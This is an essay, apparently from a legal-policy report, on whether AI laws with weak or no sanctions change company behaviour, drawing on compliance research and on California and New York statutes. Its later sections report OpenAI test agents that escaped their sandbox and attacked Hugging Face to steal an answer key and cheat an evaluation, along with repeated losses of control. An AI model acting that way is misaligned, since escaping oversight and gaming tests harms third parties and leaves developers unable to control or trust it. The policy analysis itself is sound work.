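McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, ran a laboratory version of this game. Messages that highlighted one outcome tended to produce it, even when players could see that a random device had picked the message. A human messenger had a significantly stronger effect than the device only if the researchers had chosen the messenger on merit.

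McAdams concedes that the argument fails for anyone strong enough to gain from a fight, which may explain the outcome of Norway's Housemaid Act. A maid who quoted the act to her employer risked her job, while the employer risked only some awkwardness. A large company facing a single job applicant is in much the same position as the employer. Expectations also vary between countries. *Compliance on the Cheap*, a review of McAdams's later book in New Rambler Review, was written from the reviewer's home town in India, where most drivers treat stop signs as optional, although the same sign works well elsewhere.

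The theory's most important limit is that many duties require a sacrifice. If skipping a safety test saves a developer money whatever its rivals do, knowing that they will test gives it no reason to do so. In *Expressive Law*, Iris Bohnet and Robert Cooter simulated a law by attaching an uncertain penalty to one of the choices in two kinds of game. Announcing the penalty had no effect in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but in a coordination game behaviour shifted sharply to the outcome that was better for everyone.

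Many business decisions fall between the two. Suppose that a test costs a developer $5 million. If it tests and its rival doesn't, it also loses $20 million in sales. If it skips the test and its rival doesn't, it loses $10 million because customers notice. With q as the chance that the rival tests:

expected cost of testing = 5q + 25(1 − q)

expected cost of skipping = 10q

Testing is cheaper only if q is above five sixths, or about 83%. These figures are invented, but they show why a bare announcement that works for drivers may not work for companies. The developer is willing to test, but it needs strong assurance that its rival will too, and a law with no inspections gives it little. McAdams similarly argues that people may stay with a safe choice if trying to coordinate and failing would leave them much worse off.

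### What people learn from a law

McAdams's other explanation is that people treat a law as information about what others approve of or how dangerous something is. With Dhammika Dharmapala, he argued that a majority vote can be a better guide to danger than any one legislator's opinion. If 101 legislators each have a 55% chance of being right and judge independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time.

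Real legislators don't judge independently, because they follow party leaders and listen to the same lobbyists. A member may also vote for a popular bill to take a public position while privately doubting that the danger is real. Such a vote is poor evidence about the danger, though it is good evidence about public opinion.

Other writers argue that a law can change what people want. The law professor Cass Sunstein pointed out in 1996 that the authorities rarely enforce laws against littering or failing to clean up after a dog, but that these laws lead people to expect disapproval if they break them. Cooter gave similar examples, including Berkeley's dog-fouling ordinance and no-smoking signs in airports. In this account, some people adopt the rule as their own and reproach others, who may then adopt it too. This effect could last even when nobody is watching, whereas McAdams's smoker would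 light up again in an empty room.

Funk (2004), in *Is there an expressive function of Law?*, objects that these stories include no figures from before the law and no comparison with a town without such a law. Berkeley's pavements may have been getting cleaner before the law.

Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, put conscience, money and reputation into one model. In simplified form, a person does the costly but socially useful thing if:

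concern for others × harm avoided + incentive + gain in reputation > cost

People judge others' character by whether they comply. Refusing looks terrible when almost everyone complies, and complying looks admirable when almost nobody does. Social pressure is usually weakest when both are common, because neither then reveals much about character. A company that ignores a disclosure law will therefore face more criticism if it is the only one to do so.

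Bénabou and Tirole also treat the size of a penalty as a message from a government that knows more than its citizens. If people are unsure how willing others are to help, a light penalty can suggest that most comply without being forced, which strengthens the norm. If they are unsure how much harm an activity does, a heavy penalty can persuade them that the harm is serious. A company could therefore take the lack of a fine in an AI law as a sign either that legislators trust the industry or that they don't think the danger is great.

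The model assumes that a single policymaker chooses the penalty deliberately. But legislatures often bargain over it, and a company that lobbied to remove a fine learns from the fine's absence mainly that its lobbying worked.

In a 2017 article, Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson explained why a law far from prevailing norms tends to fail. In their model, the authorities learn about many breaches from people who deal with the offender, and only those who obey the law have a reason to report. Suppose the fine is $10,000 and a law-abiding business partner reports a breach half the time. If 90% of partners obey the law, the expected fine is $4,500. If 20% do, it is $1,000, so more companies break the law and fewer report breaches. Raising the standard gradually can work better, because most people still obey the law after each step.

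Their model includes fines, so it doesn't directly describe a law without sanctions, but it suggests that the duties most likely to work without much policing are those most companies already meet. This is a reason to expect high compliance with a modest law, and to doubt that the compliance reflects much change in conduct.

### Swiss voters and a one-franc fine

The best-known field evidence comes from Switzerland, where the cantons run national elections under their own rules. In 1951, five of them made voting compulsory and fined people who didn't vote. The fine was usually one franc, less than a dollar, and officials often added it to a yearly bill. Four of the five later abolished the duty. Funk compared turnout in all the cantons at parliamentary elections from 1951 to 1999, controlling for lasting differences between cantons and changes that affected the whole country.

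Abolishing compulsory voting cut turnout by about ten percentage points on average, or about six when larger cantons are given more weight. The loss of such a small fine could hardly explain this drop. As a check, Funk looked at postal voting, which saved people a trip to the polls and so changed the incentive to vote far more than losing the fine did. It had no significant effect on turnout.

The effect varied widely between cantons. Turnout fell by 17 to 18 points in Aargau, where about 80% of people had been voting, and by roughly 5 to 11 points in Thurgau and St. Gallen. Zurich, which had the lowest turnout of the four when it dropped the duty, saw no detectable effect. It had also raised its fine to ten francs, and Funk suspects that some people came to see the fine as the price of staying at home.

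The result depends heavily on Aargau. In St. Gallen, turnout had dropped before abolition, so legislators may have been giving up a duty that people had stopped taking seriously. When Funk allowed each canton its own trend, the effect in Aargau was still about 14 points, but it was small or doubtful everywhere else. The first abolition came in 1971, the year Swiss women first voted in a national election. Funk's method removes the nationwide effect of that change, but it would miss any differences between cantons in how readily women started voting.

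The study is also limited evidence about laws with no sanctions at all, because the voting duty carried a small fine. The yearly bill reminded people of their duty, and the local official who collected the money knew who hadn't voted. Funk thinks these small penalties may have helped keep the norm strong. The study best supports the claim that repealing a familiar, widely obeyed duty can matter even if the fine is trivial. It doesn't show that passing a new duty would have the same effect in reverse.

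### Laboratory games and legal limits

In a public goods game, each player can keep money or put it into a common pot that benefits everyone. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by keeping the money. Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld used this game in *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-Deterrent* to test a penalty too small to deter a selfish player. The penalty made no real difference when the researchers imposed it, but contributions rose significantly when the players voted for it. Players who saw more votes for the penalty expected others to contribute more, and those expectations largely explained how much they gave.

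The groups that voted for the rule may already have contained more cooperative people. But even if the vote only revealed that they were cooperative, it helped them identify one another. An AI law resembles the rule the players chose if most developers publicly supported it, and the imposed rule if it was passed over their objections.

Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova (2008) kept the financial incentives in a public goods game the same and changed only the stated minimum contribution. Players gave more when the minimum was higher. Raising it partway through revived contributions temporarily, but a stated obligation couldn't sustain cooperation on its own. This suggests checking compliance with a statute in its third or fourth year as well as in the month it takes effect.

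Strong penalties can discourage people too. Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment in which an outsider who had watched the players could introduce heavy fines for shirking. Players who had been working hard took the fines as a sign that their partners were lazy, and cut their own effort. So a law might get better conduct from willing companies by leaving out a heavy fine, although it would do little about unwilling ones.

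Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023), in *Law and Norms*, measured the norms themselves in a study of about 7,000 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and China. Participants could earn money by accurately predicting how socially acceptable other people would find actions on either side of a legal limit, such as driving slightly below or slightly above the maximum speed. If the law had no influence, disapproval should rise smoothly with speed, so a sudden jump at the limit is evidence that the law affects the norm. The researchers found that laws can affect norms in this way.

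An earlier version, *Law and Norms* (Lane and Nosenzo, 2019), had around 800 participants and reported that laws "often, but not always" influenced norms. It found some evidence that the effect was stronger when a breach was more likely to be deliberate and easy to measure. This suggests that a duty such as deleting a video within 30 days would influence norms more than one such as publishing a "high-level" summary. However, the experiments measured opinions, not behaviour, and the real laws they were based on mostly carried penalties, so the respondents' disapproval may partly reflect years of enforcement.

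### Do companies behave like voters?

A law without sanctions may still influence a company through its employees, who can feel guilt and embarrassment even though the company itself cannot. Nadler (2017) argues that law influences people largely through the groups they belong to, by first changing the group's values. An engineer may care little about what the California legislature thinks but a lot about what other engineers think. If professional groups come to treat a legal duty as part of doing the job properly, that duty could affect a company from inside.

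Large companies also pay people to read statutes, so they are much less likely than a Norwegian housewife in 1949 to be unaware of one. Company law and contracts can also create consequences for breaching a duty that carries no penalty. Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors may not knowingly have the company break the law for profit, and shareholders can sue them if they do. Such suits are hard to win, but they give a company's lawyers a reason to advise obedience. Many commercial contracts also require a supplier to comply with all applicable laws, so a customer could object to a breach that no regulator would pursue.

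Competition makes companies less likely to comply with a law that carries no sanctions. A voter loses half an hour by going to the polls, but a developer that delays a model may permanently lose customers to a rival, and the manager who decides on the delay may have a bonus that depends on the release. The laboratory results therefore probably overstate how much companies will give up voluntarily, though they may be a fair guide for duties that cost little.

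Evidence on companies themselves is more useful. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied US industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Under an Environmental Protection Agency programme, companies could receive lower penalties if they reported their own violations and promised to police themselves. The study examined which plants improved after making that promise.

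Plants were more likely to keep their promises if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had promised without an explicit threat of punishment. One possible explanation is that close inspection gives plants a reason to keep their promises, while a direct threat attracts promises from plants that only want the threat to go away. Plants with poor compliance records were much less likely to follow through. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that reporting one's own violations was a good sign of future compliance only among plants with clean records.

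The study can't prove that inspections caused the improvement, because plants chose whether to make a promise and regulators chose where to inspect. But its findings make it hard to argue that self-regulation can replace enforcement. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't, although it can make good use of companies' willingness to comply.

This is awkward for the state frontier AI laws, which also rely on companies' own promises but have nothing like routine inspections except the coming Illinois audits.

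### Symbolic compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman, whose work is separate from Murray Edelman's theory of reassurance, studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination but said little about what employers had to do. In a 1992 article based on 346 organisations, Edelman argued that employers dealt with this ambiguity by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. These signalled to courts and the public that an employer took the law seriously, whether or not they changed who got hired or promoted.

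Personnel managers and lawyers then promoted the same structures to other employers as the proper way to comply. Edelman and colleagues examined 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures, often without asking whether they worked. In this way, companies largely defined what the law required of them. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", meaning that the content of the law comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to regulate.

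A law without an enforcer may be even more open to this, because no official offers a competing interpretation. Krawiec warns more generally that when companies help work out a rule's details during implementation and enforcement, those with the most at stake will use the opportunity to serve their own interests.

An office or policy can still be useful, though. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. They found that diversity training did little to bring more women and Black employees into management, while making particular people or committees responsible for results did considerably more. A policy seems more likely to have an effect if someone in the company has to answer for the outcome.

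*Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), by the law professor Ari Waldman, argued that the same thing had happened to privacy law. Companies responded to broad duties with privacy officers, impact assessments, training and checklists, and a new industry sold software that promised compliance. Staff could complete the paperwork without changing what the product collected. A 2011 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required Facebook to get regular outside assessments of its privacy programme. PwC judged the programme's controls effective for a period between 2015 and 2017 during which Cambridge Analytica held data taken from tens of millions of users.

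Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan had reached a more hopeful conclusion from interviews with chief privacy officers. They argued that vague duties had given these officers room to build privacy into business decisions, helped by the fear of Federal Trade Commission cases and by laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches. The studies may disagree partly because the researchers interviewed different people. Senior privacy officers tend to describe what their programmes aim to do, while Waldman also interviewed engineers, who could say whether anyone had asked them to change a design. Both accounts could be accurate about different companies, and the successes Bamberger and Mulligan described depended on a credible regulator.

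One way to tell real compliance from symbolic compliance is to check whether the responsible officer can delay a product and has ever done so. An assessment that has never led to a change is probably symbolic, unless the products needed none. Another is to check whether anyone outside the company measures the result the law was meant to achieve, since counts of policies and training sessions measure only the appearance of compliance.

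### Conditions to check

An assessment starts with what the duty costs a company, and whether the company would want to comply if all its rivals did and if none did. If it would comply in both cases, the law mostly requires what the company would do anyway. If it would comply only when its rivals do, a law can help by making companies confident that the others will comply, which requires public evidence of compliance. If complying is a loss in both cases, the law relies on conscience, reputation or an enforcer.

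Whether outsiders can see a breach also matters. In a second article, from 2010, Funk found that postal voting tended to reduce turnout where many people lived in small communities, probably because neighbours could no longer see who had gone to the polls. For an AI law, the practical test is whether a journalist with an internet connection could identify a company that had broken it.

Visible breaches matter only if someone cares enough to react. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) found that companies in China with the same international management certificates complied to different degrees, depending partly on what their customers wanted, how closely the customers checked and how likely they were to punish failures. Naming a particular audience and its power is therefore better than referring to "public pressure". A hospital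 buying AI software can demand documents and cancel a contract, but someone using a free chatbot will rarely do either.

The last thing to check is whether the company faces a threat from another source, such as a general consumer law, an ambitious attorney general or a credible chance of a stricter statute. The threat can be small, but the company's lawyer has to find it believable, and the best evidence of that is a past case against a similar company.

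The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer would consider this last condition the most important. As Nadler summarises his argument, law almost always needs coercive power to change what people do. Schauer warns that people often do what a law requires for unrelated reasons, which makes the law look more influential than it is. But Rasmusen (2015), reviewing Schauer's and McAdams's books in *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, notes that nobody believes penalties explain all compliance. The evidence favours Schauer for costly duties on companies, but McAdams has the better case for cheap and visible ones.

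Applied to particular duties in three statutes, the conditions give rough predictions, which assume that no enforcer acts:

| Duty | Cost of complying | Who can see a breach | Who might react | Background threat | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post some training-data summary (AB 2013) | Low | Anyone | Journalists, authors, business customers | Unfair Competition Law | Most prominent developers comply |
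| Make that summary specific and complete (AB 2013) | High, if it helps copyright plaintiffs | Mainly staff | Authors, if they find out | Weak until evidence leaks | Vague summaries |
| Delete an interview video within 30 days (Illinois) | Low | Mainly staff | The applicant | Older biometric law | Depends on the employer's routines |
| Carry out promised safety tests before a release (SB 53) | High when rivals are close | Mainly staff | Employees, researchers, large customers | Attorney general; fines up to $1 million | Kept when cheap, at risk when a release is urgent |

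Counting the developers that have posted something would make AB 2013 look successful, even if no author learned anything useful from the summaries.

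## What AI companies have done under laws that are barely enforced

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021, covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Researchers have since counted how many employers posted an audit.

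The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. An employer that used one tool unlawfully every day for a year could therefore be fined more than $500,000.

### Silence that may be lawful

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the audit reports and notices to candidates that the law requires. The students found 18 reports and 13 notices.

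The figures don't show that more than 95% of employers broke the law. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. As with the word "solely" in the Illinois interview law, an employer whose recruiters also read the CV can decide that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". An employer with no audit on its careers page may use no such tool, use one outside the definition, or be breaking the law.

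The compliance rate therefore depends on the share of employers with a covered tool, which nobody knows. If half of the 391 had one, the 18 audits would mean a compliance rate of about 9%. If one in ten did, the rate would be 46%, and if one in twenty did, 92%.

The audits that employers posted probably overrepresent good results. Auditors divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool passes 30% of men and 24% of women, the women's ratio is 0.8, and US regulators have long treated anything lower as a warning sign of discrimination. Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. Wright and colleagues suggest this may be because an employer with a bad result can drop the tool or decide that the law never covered it. Local Law 144 doesn't require anyone to fix a biased tool, but posting a poor ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination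 suit, so a cautious lawyer has good reason to advise against posting it.

The New York State Comptroller, whose office also audits city agencies, examined the department's work in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). Department staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. They couldn't confirm these cases because they, too, couldn't see how much weight each employer gave its software. Still, they found more than the department did because they looked harder.

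The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department. Even if every call had gone through, there might not have been many complaints, because an applicant who never got a notice has no reason to suspect that software was involved.

The law did have some effect. Few employers published bias audits before it, so most of the 18 probably exist because of it.

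### Short summaries of training data

Compliance with AB 2013 is easier to check than compliance with Local Law 144, since nearly every developer of a generative AI system that Californians can use has to post a summary. Nobody seems to have published a count like the New York one, but the most prominent developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have posted summaries.

Before the AB 2013 summaries, OpenAI and Anthropic had for years described their training data in a sentence or two in the documents they release with new models. They mentioned public web pages, data from partners, and material from users and paid contractors. The summaries answer more questions, such as whether the data include copyrighted works, but they still mostly describe categories of sources and don't name individual datasets. A novelist who reads one learns little more than that the data may include books.

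Even so, the act may have kept disclosure from getting worse. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard led by Stanford researchers, the average company's score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies were most secretive about. Many of the questions changed between the two editions, so the scores are only roughly comparable. If companies were becoming more secretive, though, even a short summary in 2026 may be more than they would otherwise have published.

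Shen and colleagues, in their January 2026 paper on three disclosure fallacies, would blame the thin summaries mostly on a "specification gap", where the required disclosure doesn't match the goal. An author wants to know whether a developer used a particular book, and a list of categories doesn't show that, even if it is accurate and complete. They also warn of an enforcement gap and an impact gap, where accurate information changes neither what developers do nor what the public understands. Fines would not fix the specification or impact gap, so if California added a $1 million penalty to AB 2013, the author would still get a list of categories.

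The EU's template for training-data summaries is more specific, requiring large developers to list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Outsiders can't easily verify the list, but they can see at once if it's missing, and website owners may be able to check it against their own traffic records.

In the last days of 2025, xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in federal court to block AB 2013. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI argued that its datasets were trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", and that forcing it to reveal them was unconstitutional. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the act while the case went on, finding that xAI hadn't shown it would have to give up any trade secret.

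The ruling helps the act survive but may not help anyone who wants to use it. A law that requires only a high-level summary is easier to defend against a trade-secret claim because such a summary reveals little. But developers can cite the same reading of the law when someone complains that their summaries are vague.

The lawsuit is also evidence about what companies expect. A company that asks a court to block a law before anyone has enforced it must normally show a credible threat of enforcement. AB 2013 names no enforcer, so xAI's case depended on treating Bonta as able to enforce it anyway, presumably through the Unfair Competition Law. A company that pays lawyers to fight a law with no fine doesn't regard that law as meaningless, whatever its public summary looks like.

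### Who gets the credit for safety frameworks

SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026, but most of them already had one. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish such frameworks. Meta published one in February 2025, and xAI published a draft. A count of frameworks in 2026 would therefore overstate the law's effect.

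A change Anthropic made at the deadline is better evidence. In December 2025 it published a new document written for SB 53, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. A promise that appears only in a voluntary policy probably isn't part of the "frontier AI framework" that SB 53 lets the state enforce. Anthropic may have had other reasons for separating them, since a company can revise a voluntary policy more freely as the science changes. But when a broken promise can cost $1 million, lawyers at any developer could see the advantage of promising less in the document the state can enforce.

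Companies' record on voluntary promises gives some idea of what they do without a statute. In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from leading AI companies, including on outside testing of models and protecting model weights. Sixteen companies had signed by mid-2024. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen on their public behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half.

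The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero is ambiguous, like an employer's empty careers page in New York, because the researchers scored what companies had disclosed. A company might guard its weights closely without saying how. But the low scores show that outsiders had no way to check one of the commitments that mattered most for security.

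Companies can also withdraw voluntary promises. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades leading developers in its AI Safety Index. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the latest edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger points.

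SB 53 can't have caused all of this. OpenAI had already announced in April 2025, before the bill covered safety frameworks, that it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, after the act took effect, and dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards. Competition explains both changes at least as well as fear of a fine does. The act didn't stop the second change and wasn't designed to, since a developer may weaken even the framework that SB 53 covers as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

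So the act's clearest contribution is that the attorney general can now sue a developer just for ignoring its own framework. Before 2026, such a developer faced criticism and perhaps a claim that it had misled people. How much difference the change makes depends on whether the attorney general ever sues.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that the release broke SB 53. The group read the framework as requiring extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving developers or hiding abilities, for a model with that rating, and said OpenAI had released the model without them.

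OpenAI denied the watchdog's claim (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim*, 2026). The company said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model had both a high cybersecurity rating and the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

Both readings may be honest, which makes it hard to enforce a promise that the company wrote itself. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but they tend to give the defendant the benefit of the doubt when a statute imposes a penalty. Nobody knows which approach a California judge would take to a safety framework, because no court has had to interpret one.

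Bonta's office told reporters that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but wouldn't confirm or deny any investigation. It has announced no case over the release. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that Bonta said in late 2025 that the office would hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". An attorney general with a new team might sensibly avoid starting with a dispute over the meaning of one sentence in a framework when nobody had been harmed.

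Five months later, OpenAI's models did cause harm, again involving cybersecurity and models that didn't behave as their developers intended. That makes the February complaint look less like a technicality, but it doesn't show that enforcing SB 53 in February would have prevented the harm. The harm came from different models during internal testing, while the Midas Project's complaint concerned a public release.

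### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing unreleased models, its AI agents got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents acting together. *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), which state attorneys general sent on 4 August, describes the agents' aim as stealing an answer key to cheat on the evaluation. KALW's *Lawmakers demand more safeguards on OpenAI, following cyber attack* (2026) reports that METR, an outside evaluator, found that 1,200 agents were involved. OpenAI has said it didn't authorise any of it.

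Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days after it happened, and made a public statement on 21 July.

KQED reported that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to tell the state. The act's reporting duty covers "critical safety incidents", which KQED summarised as those that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. KQED also said the act excludes the type of evaluation OpenAI was running. That is close to right, but the definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour and show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

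OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion didn't apply. It would be harder to show a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI could answer that an attack on one company to find test answers fell far short of that. KQED's conclusion is therefore probably correct, but more because of the act's high threshold for harm than because of the exclusion.

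Whitford (2026), in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, describes the wider problem as how lawmakers should deal with serious testing incidents that pose no imminent risk of catastrophe. This is more uncomfortable because California's legislators narrowed the definition in the bill's last months, at least for stolen model weights.

A wider reporting duty might have changed little here. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report, and OpenAI had disclosed the incident publicly by about then. The attack also had an outside victim, whose own security staff noticed it first. The duty would matter far more for incidents that no outsider notices. Bonta says OpenAI has since admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Without a reporting duty, the state learned that figure only after a scandal led it to ask.

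SB 53 also requires California's Office of Emergency Services to publish a yearly summary of reported incidents, starting in 2027. If companies report only what the definition covers, the first summary could be almost empty, and readers who don't know the definition might take that as good news. They could misread New York's empty careers pages in the same way.

Senator Wiener told KQED that the law was still strong, though the work wasn't finished. In August, OpenAI asked California to add rules to the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company had opposed the law before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

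OpenAI may have made the change because it had learned from what happened. It may also have wanted its rivals to carry a burden it could no longer avoid, since reporters and regulators were already asking about its own incidents. The offer deserves some caution because the request came less than two weeks before the legislature's session ended on 31 August, too late for much to pass in 2026.

### Suing under older law

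State attorneys general didn't wait for new statutes. Fifteen of them demanded that OpenAI preserve every record of the attack, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. Bonta's office announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, four months after the attack. The Texas biometric law, by contrast, went unused for almost 13 years. This time the harm was public, the defendant was famous, and the victim had published its own account.

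Bonta relies on two old, general kinds of law. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The state also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, a claim against someone who endangers or disturbs the community at large.

**Safety statements.** The word "fraudulent" in the Unfair Competition Law lets it cover a company's statements about safety. In a suit by the state, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured people that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had got out. On this theory, OpenAI's description of its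 testing is part of the offence, and the testing might have been lawful if OpenAI had described it accurately.

Nike's experience is the best precedent. In the 1990s the company answered criticism of its suppliers' factories with press releases and letters defending how workers were treated. Marc Kasky, a California activist, sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, alleging that the statements were false. Nike replied that the First Amendment protected them as part of a public debate. In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 for Kasky, holding that a company's factual claims about its own operations can count as commercial speech even when they are part of a public controversy. Nike later settled for $1.5 million. OpenAI's safety statements, if specific enough, are also factual claims about its own operations.

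Such a case could fail if the company's statement is too vague. Courts don't punish a company for saying that it cares deeply about safety, because nobody can prove that false, but they can act on a claim that staff monitor every test if nobody did. SB 53 therefore has an indirect use beyond its own penalty clause, because it makes developers publish statements about their precautions, and a specific statement that turns out to be false can support a suit under general law. The risk of such a suit also gives companies another reason to write vaguely.

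MLex (2026) reported in August that some observers doubted whether consumer protection law fits internal tests of products that nobody has bought. The objection has some force, because Hugging Face wasn't misled into buying anything. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes a more ordinary case, filed in June, in which Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT to the public as safe while it gave users dangerous advice. Bonta seems to answer that OpenAI made its statements to customers and the public, regardless of who was hurt later, and that running unsafe tests is itself an unfair way to do business.

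**Public nuisance.** This claim doesn't depend on statements. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order making paint companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. They settled for $305 million two years later. Other courts have read nuisance law more narrowly. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law didn't cover the marketing of a lawful product. OpenAI can also argue that the attack is over, so there is nothing left to abate. The state replies that the more than 80 incidents show a continuing danger to anything connected to the internet.

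### Is SB 53 in the complaint?

The complaint's cover page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code section on abating public nuisances, but not SB 53. Bonta doesn't mention SB 53 in the introduction either, even though he accuses OpenAI of not following its own internal policies, which is almost exactly what SB 53 forbids.

The act could still be part of the case, because the cover page needn't list every statute behind an "unlawful" practice. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, reports an allegation that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for. The state could use that alleged lapse as the "unlawful" practice, as the "unfair" one, or as proof that OpenAI's statements were false. But according to the summary, the state seeks $2,500 for each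 violation by each defendant, which is the penalty under the Unfair Competition Law, not SB 53. If the summary is right, the state isn't seeking SB 53's penalties, and the act is at most a supporting argument.

The smaller figure could still add up to as much money, because the total again depends on how a judge counts violations. If a judge counted each of the 80 or so losses of control once against each defendant, the Unfair Competition Law would allow about $400,000. SB 53 would allow up to $80 million for the same incidents, if each loss of control were a separate breach of the framework. If the judge instead counted each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions the agents took, the Unfair Competition Law's maximum would be $88 million.

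Bonta may care more about the court order. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. An order requiring proper safeguards during testing would resemble the duty of reasonable care in the vetoed SB 1047, but it would apply to only one company and only after harm.

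| Route | What the state has to show | Most it can get | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incident reporting | The attack was a "critical safety incident" | $1 million per violation | Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion |
| SB 53, own framework | OpenAI didn't do what its framework promised | $1 million per violation | OpenAI can dispute what the framework meant |
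| Unfair Competition Law | Safety statements were likely to mislead, or the testing was unfair or unlawful | $2,500 per violation, plus a court order | Vague statements; doubts about internal testing |
| Public nuisance | A continuing danger to a large part of the public | An order to remove the danger | Courts disagree about how far nuisance law stretches |

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office. This is a better defense against the charge of carelessness than against the charge of deception, because a company can work hard on a problem after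 July and still have described it wrongly before then.

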